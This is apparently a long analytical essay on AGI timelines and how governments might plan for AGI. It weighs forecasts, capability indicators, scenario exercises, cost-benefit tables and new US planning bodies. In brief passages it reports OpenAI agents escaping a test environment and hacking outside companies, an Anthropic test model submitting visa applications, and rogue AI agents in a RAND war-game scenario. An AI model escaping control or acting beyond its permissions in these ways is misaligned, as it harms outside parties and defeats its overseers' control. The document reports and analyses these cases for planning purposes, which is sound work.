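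Sarma and colleagues reply that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, so the shift can't be only a sales pitch. This is good evidence about the direction of the shift but weaker about the date, because the methods share sources and assumptions. The AI Futures Project gave some weight to the beliefs of company researchers when it shortened its timelines in April. In February, a model by METR's Thomas Kwa put 99% automation of AI research at around 2032, and METR's *Notes* describes it as a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's own model. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also wrote most of the first draft of the RAND review, under the direction of human researchers who checked and revised it.

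Companies also influence the evidence. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only when OpenAI announced a model's score. Anthropic chose what to leave out of the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to avoid helping competitors, though METR could say when its conclusions depended on the missing material.

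Readers should discount companies' forecasts but not ignore them. Todd concludes that almost nobody except the company heads expected the progress of 2025 and 2026, which suggests that ignoring the heads' views would have made forecasts worse.

### Four indicators to watch

The best-known indicator is the length of task that AI can complete alone. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks because the best models could complete nearly all the old ones.

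Estimates of how fast AI task length is growing are more reliable than estimates of the length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to account for uncertainty in how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in the human times could make the task length 2.3 times too high or too low, so a reported 40 hours could be anything from 17 to 92. Equal growth in task length also does not always mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI, so the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

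The indicator is also a better guide to work that a computer can check than to work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If people still have to choose what to research, AI's ability to complete longer coding tasks will bring AGI closer by less than the trend suggests.

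The share of AI research done by AI is more direct evidence of whether AI progress will speed up further progress. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. In November, Lifland and colleagues extrapolated from the company's automation figures and projected a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027.

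A rising share does not guarantee faster progress, because companies may need more automation to keep up the present pace as discoveries get harder. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled suggests that automation is doing more than offsetting this difficulty, but the doubling may have another cause. A post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's collection of comments, points out that OpenAI's pace also roughly doubled in 2024, when it started training models to reason at length. Anthropic may have had the same one-off gain a year later, in which case the faster pace could continue without speeding up further. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on three of its four measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models. The exception was a test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

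Training loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Researchers measure it after pretraining, before the stages that teach the model to reason and follow instructions. In November OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since February, about seven times as fast.

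This apparently strong evidence of acceleration may instead reflect OpenAI catching up. According to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, the company had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. That account fits the data fairly well, since pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Mowshowitz also reports that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly an artefact of the measurement. Broader indexes of ability show no comparable break. To explain this gap, METR suggested on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use longer output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), but this is only a hypothesis.

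Productivity is the slowest of the four indicators to respond, because firms have to adopt AI before it affects national figures. Estimates vary widely even for individual programmers. In early 2025, METR found that AI made experienced developers 19% slower. A later METR study found that it made them 4% to 20% faster. METR thought this estimate was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. By April 2026, Anthropic staff reported a fourfold speedup in coding. If national productivity stays flat, AGI could still be close, but diffusion is probably slow.

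### Automatic triggers and scheduled reviews

An automatic trigger commits people in advance to a response they may later dislike. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed one based on training loss. Companies would agree on a series of limits and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A fixed limit makes it harder for a company to find an excuse to continue when a rival is close behind.

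A company can obey the proposed limit on training loss and still build a more dangerous model. Anthropic's reply to the proposal, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), points out that training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of ability and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems.

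Sarma and colleagues prefer triggers that start a reassessment without dictating the response. They are wary of automatic "trip wires" because AI has already passed professional exams, scored near the maximum on difficult benchmarks and gained users very quickly without any dramatic change in policy. People disagreed about what each milestone meant, and the right response depended on circumstances nobody had foreseen. This history also shows a risk with reviews, because officials who are free to interpret each milestone can dismiss all of them.

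Their two examples of triggers are AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revisit plans that assume AGI will arrive late. Both looked fairly distant when the review came out in early 2026.

By METR's measure, AI has not clearly reached the first trigger, two weeks of work. The best models succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person a week, and at the present rate they would reach two weeks in about March 2027. But the estimates of how long the tasks take people are uncertain enough that the models may already have reached it. The trigger also doesn't specify how often the AI has to succeed, so a government that required 90% reliability would wait longer than one that accepted 50%.

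The second is just as hard to judge. Anthropic's 26% is about half the threshold, and work that Claude leads under supervision may not count as substantially automated. If the share rises in a straight line from February's figure, it will reach 50% in early 2027. If it follows the S-shaped curve common in the spread of new technologies, it probably passed 50% in the autumn of 2026. Judging the whole industry would also require comparable figures from other companies.

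Both triggers are close enough that a government should review its long-timeline plans now. A review takes a few officials a few weeks, so an unnecessary one would waste little time, but waiting for better measurements could use up most of the time left if the early forecasts are right.

Scheduled reviews avoid arguments about whether AI has reached a threshold, but they can come too late. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold between yearly reviews and by less than 80% between quarterly ones. The AI Futures Project planned quarterly updates in 2026, but other work delayed the second update until August. It published the third five days after METR's November report. A government could review its plans every quarter and hold an extra review when an indicator changes sharply.

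A plan can also require more evidence for major responses than for minor ones. Suppose a government watches three indicators, each with a 20% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. If they err independently, at least one will give a false alarm 49% of the time, but two or more will do so only about 10% of the time. When the change is real, at least one will detect it 99% of the time, and two or more about 90%. One alarm is therefore enough for a review, and two could trigger a major measure, such as a pause between models, unless a named minister decides against it and explains why. The indicators would have to come from different companies and methods, because three figures from Anthropic could all be wrong for the same reason.

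## The argument for treating AGI as a planning scenario

Sarma and colleagues think disagreement about when AGI will arrive is a poor reason for governments not to plan for it. Defence planners disagree about how likely a particular war is and still prepare for it. They choose scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and need preparation, and they work out responses to each. The RAND review proposes using AGI forecasts in the same way, to supply planning scenarios rather than a date to plan around.

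The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AGI could plausibly arrive within the period for which a government plans.
2. Its consequences would be very large.
3. Useful responses take a long time to build, so a government that waits for proof will be too late.
4. Preparing costs little compared with the harm it could prevent.
5. Governments should therefore prepare now, without first agreeing on a probability.

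The first premise has become hard to reject. Ord's timelines are longer than those of most forecasters in the news, but he still gives a 50% chance of arrival by 2038, and governments routinely plan power lines and pensions further ahead than that. The second premise is nearly as hard to reject, although slow diffusion could spread the consequences over decades. The EU took more than five years to get from a proposed AI law to enforcement, which supports the third. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, a short statement from its centre on the geopolitics of AGI, reports the same finding across the centre's research, that governments need to develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it comes.

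The fourth premise is the weakest, because "preparing" can mean anything from a two-hour exercise to a $500 billion project. It also assumes that preparation works. Let *p* be the chance that AGI arrives in the planning period, *D* the harm it would do to an unprepared country, *q* the share of that harm that a programme would prevent, and *C* the programme's cost. The programme is worth having if

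*p* > *C* / (*qD*)

A $1 billion programme that would prevent 1% of a $1 trillion loss from AGI is worth funding if AGI has more than a 10% chance of arriving, so a minister who thinks the chance is 20% and one who thinks it is 80% can both vote for it. But a $20 billion programme that would prevent $50 billion of harm needs a chance above 40%. Early in 2026, Ord gave transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years, while Kokotajlo's forecast implied about 45% for a similar milestone, so the second programme would be worth funding on Kokotajlo's forecast but not on Ord's.

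### The comparison with Taiwan and 9/11

The RAND review compares AGI with a war over Taiwan and with an attack like that of 11 September 2001. It argues that both call for thorough planning, even if officials think them unlikely. The comparison works well for the plans themselves, because officials can rehearse a response without settling how likely the event is. The commission that investigated the 2001 attacks listed a failure of imagination among the government's main faults. Officials who had rehearsed an attack with hijacked airliners would have known sooner whom to call and who could ground the other flights.

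The comparison with an invasion of Taiwan works less well in other respects. Planners know roughly what an invasion would involve, because they can count ships, study the beaches and watch for troops gathering. An invasion would also start on a particular day, whereas people already disagree about whether AGI exists, so a plan that starts "when AGI arrives" might never start. A government would do better to plan for events it could recognise, such as the theft of an advanced model, AI agents that nobody can switch off, or a sudden wave of layoffs.

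Planners can also use history to roughly estimate how often countries invade their neighbours and terrorists attack cities, but they have no such record for AGI. Most of the companies building AGI are American, so the US government can affect when AGI arrives and what it is like far more directly than it can affect a decision in Beijing.

Preparing for a war over Taiwan is expensive. For the 2025 fiscal year, the Pentagon asked for $9.9 billion for its Pacific Deterrence Initiative, which pays for bases, exercises and equipment in the region. Congress would hardly spend that much every year if it thought a war with China was very unlikely. The comparison therefore supports writing and rehearsing plans for AGI without agreeing on how probable it is, but it doesn't support large spending without that agreement.

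### Remote dangers and limited attention

Taken literally, the argument could justify spending on almost anything. If a danger would cost the world $1,000 trillion, about eight times its yearly output, but had a one in a million chance of happening, the expected loss would be $1 billion. It would then seem worth spending up to $1 billion to remove the danger. It is easy to think of a hundred such dangers, and the same reasoning would justify spending up to $100 billion to remove them all. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a big enough threat justifies handing over any sum, however unlikely the threat is.

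The word "plausible" in the first premise is supposed to exclude such cases, but it can do so only if it means something like "above a certain probability". AGI easily meets that threshold, but the particular disasters in AGI scenarios may not. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2038, and a rogue AI would then have a 2% chance of disabling the power grid, the chance of that disaster is 1%. A planner who used the 50% figure to justify a plan for the grid would overstate the probability of the disaster fiftyfold.

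Ministers' attention is also scarce. Britain's National Risk Register listed 89 serious risks in its 2023 edition. If a committee of ministers discussed them for two hours every fortnight, each would get about 35 minutes a year. A single two-hour exercise on AGI would take the time needed for a year's discussion of three or four other risks. That could well be worthwhile, but the ministers would have to judge AGI more important than whatever they dropped, which depends partly on how likely it is.

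People tend to give vivid scenarios too much weight. In a 1982 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the next year. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then break off relations. The second group's typical estimate was more than three times as high, though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. Detailed stories about AGI could mislead officials in the same way, because each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true.

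The attacks of 2001 shifted American emergency planning towards terrorism. The Government Accountability Office found that by 2005, almost three quarters of the federal homeland security grants for police, firefighters and other emergency workers went to programmes focused on terrorism. That August, Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans and killed more than a thousand people. Radios and trained crews are useful in both terrorist attacks and hurricanes, but buses to evacuate people without cars are of little use against a bomb.

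Sarma and colleagues expect plans for hard scenarios to produce tools that also work in easier ones. This is often true, but not always. Britain had planned for years for a severe influenza pandemic, but the public inquiry into Covid-19 concluded in 2024 that it had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners concentrated on coping with a virus they assumed nobody could stop, and gave too little thought to preventing its spread. Similarly, a government that prepares only for a rogue superintelligence might be badly placed if AGI led to mass unemployment or a coup instead.

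### How rough a probability is enough

Governments that plan for unlikely disasters estimate their probability only roughly. Britain's register puts each risk into one of five bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%, and most of the bands are about five times as wide as the one below. It put another pandemic in the second-highest band, 5% to 25% within five years. Ord's and Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecasts for transformative AI differ by a factor of more than two, but both would fall in the top two bands, Ord's in the same band as the pandemic and Kokotajlo's in the one above. The register rates specific emergencies, though, so a disaster caused by AGI would belong in a lower band than AGI's arrival.

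A rough figure matters more when deciding how much to spend. Suppose $1 billion of preparation would prevent $10 billion of harm if AGI arrived, and each quadrupling of spending would only double the harm prevented.

| Chance that AGI arrives in the period | Best budget | Expected net gain from the best budget | Expected net gain from spending $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.25 billion | $0.25 billion | Zero |
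| 20% | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 50% | $6.25 billion | $6.25 billion | $4 billion |
| 80% | $16 billion | $16 billion | $7 billion |

Some preparation is worthwhile in every row of the table, so people with very different forecasts can agree to start. But a probability five times as high justifies a budget 25 times as large. Small disagreements matter much less. A planner who budgets for 50% when the true figure is 40% or 60% gives up only $0.25 billion of the possible gain. A government therefore needs to know whether the probability is roughly 10% or roughly 50%, but it doesn't need a precise forecast.

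### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that planning for AGI is useful. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to change the world about as much and as gradually as electricity or the internet did, with people in control throughout.

They start with diffusion, which they expect to be slow. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until owners redesigned whole buildings around them. They expect adoption to be slower still where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals, because users and regulators insist on evidence that a system is safe. On this view, even if AI's capabilities jumped suddenly, its effects would be gradual.

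Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. An AI system may be more intelligent than its users and still be unable to do much harm if they restrict what it can access, monitor what it does and can switch it off. Both researchers expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI in these ways.

They would put most defences where attacks reach their targets, and rely less on safeguards in the model itself. A request to a model for a persuasive email looks the same whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, because the difference lies in what the user does next. Email filters, browsers and banks are better placed to stop the theft, no matter which model or person wrote the message.

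"AI as Normal Technology" argues that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. It recommends resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from shocks that nobody can foresee in detail. This includes protecting critical systems, requiring companies to report incidents, protecting whistleblowers, funding research on risks and building technical expertise in government. The paper opposes attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. If such limits are based on a fear of superintelligence and AI turns out to be a normal technology, the limits will have concentrated power, weakened competition and created a few points whose failure would affect everyone.

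A companion essay, *AGI Is Not a Milestone*, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. Everyone could see that the bomb had worked, and it changed relations between states at once. The essay argues that no AI test result would have that effect, so a government that plans around AGI is waiting for an event that may never be visible.

Their account of diffusion has held up fairly well for ordinary firms, most of which still make little use of AI. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that it fits AI companies much less well. A company that builds a better research assistant can use it the same day, without redesigning a factory or persuading a regulator. A rival's spies or a few ambitious insiders could also use it before slower adopters such as hospitals do.

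The argument about control depends on the controls working. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and hacked outside companies, even though people had already restricted what the agents could reach. People did regain control, which Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly count in their favour, but the incident showed that restrictions depend on the software that enforces them.

It is hard to plan for resilience without judging how likely different shocks are. A hospital that keeps its own backup systems and rehearses working without a network will cope better with a storm or a cyberattack, whether by people or by rogue AI. But no country can protect every hospital, port and water company against everything, so officials have to choose which shocks to prepare for first. Some useful measures also do little for general resilience. For example, deciding in advance who may order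 a company to stop a dangerous training run is useful only if such runs are possible.

Late in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with several of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until what they called strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. They also agreed that governments should be able to track what AI companies are doing and should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. Their remaining dispute is largely about how likely strong AGI is in the near future, so it matters more for expensive or restrictive measures than for cheap ones.

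### The British government's five scenarios

In July 2026 Britain's Government Office for Science published five AI scenarios for testing policy. Aldane (2026), in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, reported that the office described them as "a structured way of exploring plausible AI futures". Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds serve a similar purpose for American foreign policy.

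The office had used the approach before. In 2023, it wrote five scenarios for 2030 for the AI summit at Bletchley Park. They varied in how capable AI was, who owned it and had access to it, how safe it was, how widely people used it, and how well countries were cooperating. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", developers release highly capable models that anyone can download, and misuse and accidents follow. "AI Disrupts the Workforce" has widespread automation and rising unemployment. "AI 'Wild West'" has many moderately capable systems and a lot of crime. In "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", a very general system seems safe, but nobody is sure. In "AI Disappoints", progress is slow and investors lose patience.

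Officials can avoid the dispute about when AGI will arrive by fixing the year and varying the technology. They only have to say what they would do if AI were very capable in 2030, and if it were not.

To test a policy, officials ask whether it would achieve its aim in each scenario and what would make it fail. For example, a plan to control dangerous uses by placing conditions on the largest AI developers could work well in "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge" if a few companies ran the system. It would fail in "Unpredictable Advanced AI", because people can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and it would do little in the "Wild West", where many developers are small or abroad. The officials might then keep the conditions and add better fraud detection at banks, which helps regardless of who built the model. In "AI Disappoints", they would ask whether the conditions still justified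 their cost to companies.

This test is good at exposing hidden assumptions, but passing in four out of five scenarios does not mean a policy has an 80% chance of working, because the scenarios may not be equally likely. Scenarios that end in 2030 are also of limited help in evaluating a power line or a doctoral programme, whose value depends on what happens in the 2030s and 2040s.

### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

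Written scenarios give officials time to think that they would not have in a crisis. RAND's exercises simulate a meeting of the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. *Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one of these exercises.

Each exercise lasts two hours and has ten to sixteen players, who are chosen for their careers and knowledge and don't need to prepare. They play members of the committee, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack is under way and the government can't tell who is behind it. The players discuss options from their staffs and advise the president how to respond. By the second turn, set about a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that no one controls, which are spreading through the world's computer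 networks and damaging economies and armed forces for no known reason. The players have to advise the president again.

Their advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. The responses they favoured against China, against terrorists and against a rogue AI were incompatible with one another, so a wrong early guess could have committed the country to a harmful course. They therefore wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly. Many thought an effective response might be almost impossible by the second turn, because the agents had already spread so far.

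The players named three things they wished the government already had:

- people who could analyse an unfamiliar AI system within a very short time, probably with help from AI companies, where most of the experts work;
- secure communications and backups for power, water and other essential systems;
- a detailed plan for finding compromised machines, including robots, and shutting them down.

None of these depends on when AGI arrives, and the first two would be useful against an ordinary cyberattack. The exercise is therefore a good argument for premise three, but not for premise one, because RAND's designers wrote the attack into the scenario. The four runs also involved at most 64 people, and players who have just spent two hours in an imaginary AI disaster may well rate preparation for one more highly than they normally would.

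Smith and colleagues argue that because AGI's effects are so uncertain, the United States is unlikely to deal with them mainly by passing laws in advance. They think its policy will probably develop through a series of crises. If so, ready-made plans are more useful there than in a country that legislated early. But a planning exercise achieves little unless someone funds the follow-up. In July 2004, American emergency planners rehearsed a hurricane that flooded New Orleans. They had not finished the resulting plans when Hurricane Katrina struck thirteen months later.

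### No-regrets actions

The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, gathered about 80 people at the US Capitol on 18 September 2025 to discuss what the government could do without a reliable date for AGI's arrival. Participants included two members of Congress and experts from RAND, the Carnegie Endowment and industry. Their estimates of when AGI would arrive varied widely, and several distrusted the term itself, but they broadly agreed on the value of "no-regrets" actions.

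The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (January 2026) sets out six options drawn from the discussion. The organisers drew up the list afterwards and the participants did not formally endorse it. The options differ in how well they would hold up if AGI came late.

| Option | Worth having if AGI comes after 2050? | How it could disappoint |
|---|---|---|
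| Definitions and warning signs based on what AI can do | Yes, if officials keep revising them | People argue over whether AI has met them |
| Government ability to test advanced AI | Yes, for the models of the day | Companies refuse access, or the tests go out of date |
| War games and contingency plans | Yes, if they also cover ordinary hacking and accidents | Nobody pays for the follow-up |
| Trusted channels for information from AI companies | Yes | Companies report late or leave out the worst |
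| A coordination centre for the whole government | Perhaps | It takes staff from offices that already do the work |
| Closer work with allies in the AI supply chain | Yes | Talks produce statements and little else |

The coordination centre is the most doubtful proposal. The Federation would model it partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, which the United States created after the 2001 attacks to bring together intelligence from many agencies. Such a centre can stop warnings from getting lost between departments. But reorganisations have already slowed the Pentagon's AI oversight office, and if AGI arrives in 2028, the government might spend much of the remaining time reorganising. Naming one official to coordinate the existing offices would be faster and easier to reverse.

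"No regrets" is a strong claim even for the other five, because each takes money and skilled people from something else. The phrase is best kept for measures whose benefits would justify those resources even if AGI never came.

### What the US government is planning

Congress has explicitly told the Pentagon to plan for AGI. The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, required the secretary of defence to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and that its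 members include the services' second-ranking leaders and the head of the Pentagon's AI office.

The law requires these officials to forecast how AI will develop, assess adversaries' progress, study the threats and draft policies to reduce them. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, points out that the act never defines AGI. The committee must therefore define it before forecasting when it will arrive, and its choice of definition could move the forecast by many years.

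An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would require the Pentagon's AI office to set up a team to continuously monitor China's progress towards AGI. The idea is sensible under any timeline, because a false belief that a rival is about to win the race to AGI could start a war. But the office is already short of staff, so the new team would need its own people.

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a separate White House body, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate federal AI policy and deal with companies, consumer groups and the operators of essential services. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and they report directly to the president and the White House chief of staff,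 according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that at that day's meeting the task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and essential infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability". The task force did not discuss new laws or rules. It is also building a system for AI companies to give early warning of breaches and hacks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

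Neither body plans around a particular date for AGI. The Pentagon's committee comes closer, because its task includes analysing AGI's "development trajectories and timelines", according to *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, a summary by the advocacy group ARI. It could use that analysis to write plans for several dates. The task force has deadlines, but has not tied its work to a forecast. Its three subjects make sense whenever AGI arrives, and an early-warning system closely resembles the fourth of the Federation's options. The task force's agenda is less useful for slower problems, such as mass unemployment or the concentration of power in a few companies.

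The federal government's new term for AI may make planning harder. An executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows, while keeping the existing legal definition. If an agency uses the new term for both a program that sorts tax forms and a system that outperforms every human expert, a plan for "the arrival of Super Intelligence" has no clear meaning. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose to Congress an updated definition, which could restore the distinction between the two kinds of system.

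The two reports are due within two weeks of each other. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, the reports may be the last full reviews the government completes before then. If it arrives in 2038, their conclusions will be long out of date, and it will matter more whether the two bodies, or their successors, are still meeting.

### One policy tested against three dates

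Nearly every list of no-regrets actions includes a public laboratory that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government decides in January 2027 to build one that costs $100 million a year and takes two years to become fully effective. From its second year, its tests of ordinary models are worth $50 million a year because they find flaws before criminals do. If AGI arrives when the laboratory is fully effective, its warnings prevent $3 billion of harm. If the laboratory is only half built, they prevent $1 billion. By the 2050s, there is an even chance that budget cuts have left it unable to give useful warnings about AGI.

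| AGI arrives in | State of the laboratory | Cost by then | Value of ordinary tests | Value when AGI arrives | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | Half built | $0.15 billion | $0.03 billion | $1 billion | Gain of $0.9 billion |
| Mid-2038 | Fully effective | $1.15 billion | $0.53 billion | $3 billion | Gain of $2.4 billion |
| Mid-2055 | Even chance of being useless | $2.85 billion | $1.38 billion | $1.5 billion on average | About zero |

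The laboratory is clearly worth building for the first two dates and roughly breaks even for the third. At a discount rate of 3% a year, it loses about $0.4 billion if AGI arrives in 2055. It is then a no-regrets action only if its ordinary tests are worth at least $70 million a year, or 70% of its annual cost. A government that expects AGI very late should therefore judge the laboratory mainly on how well it tests the hospital software and coding agents in use at the time.

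The date also affects what kind of laboratory to build. A laboratory built for 2028 most needs access to the models that companies use internally, which inspectors would miss if they saw only finished products. The government also has to decide who can act on a bad result.

If AGI arrives in 2038, the laboratory has time to train its own specialists and develop better tests. It will need to keep replacing those tests, since Sarma and colleagues found that models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release. Old tests could do real damage if a minister took a pass as proof of safety. If AGI arrives after 2050, the hardest task is keeping the laboratory competent for a quarter of a century. Regular work on present models helps with that too, because staff who never find anything useful are easy to cut.

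Whether to pay for a faster laboratory depends on how likely AGI is to arrive in 2028, when the faster laboratory would be ready but the ordinary one would not. Suppose spending an extra $400 million a year for three years would make the laboratory fully effective within one year instead of two. If AGI arrives in mid-2028, the extra spending produces a net gain of $1.4 billion. If AGI arrives later, the extra $1.2 billion is wasted. The spending is therefore worthwhile only if AGI has at least about a 46% chance of arriving in 2028, and very few forecasters would put the chance that high.

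Suppose the government could get the same result for a single payment of $50 million by borrowing experts from universities and companies and renting computing power. That would be worthwhile if the chance of AGI arriving in 2028 were above 2.5%. Even Ord's forecast from before METR's report, a one in five chance spread over five years, comes to about 4% a year. A minister should therefore reject the first plan and fund the second, whether they believe Ord or Kokotajlo.
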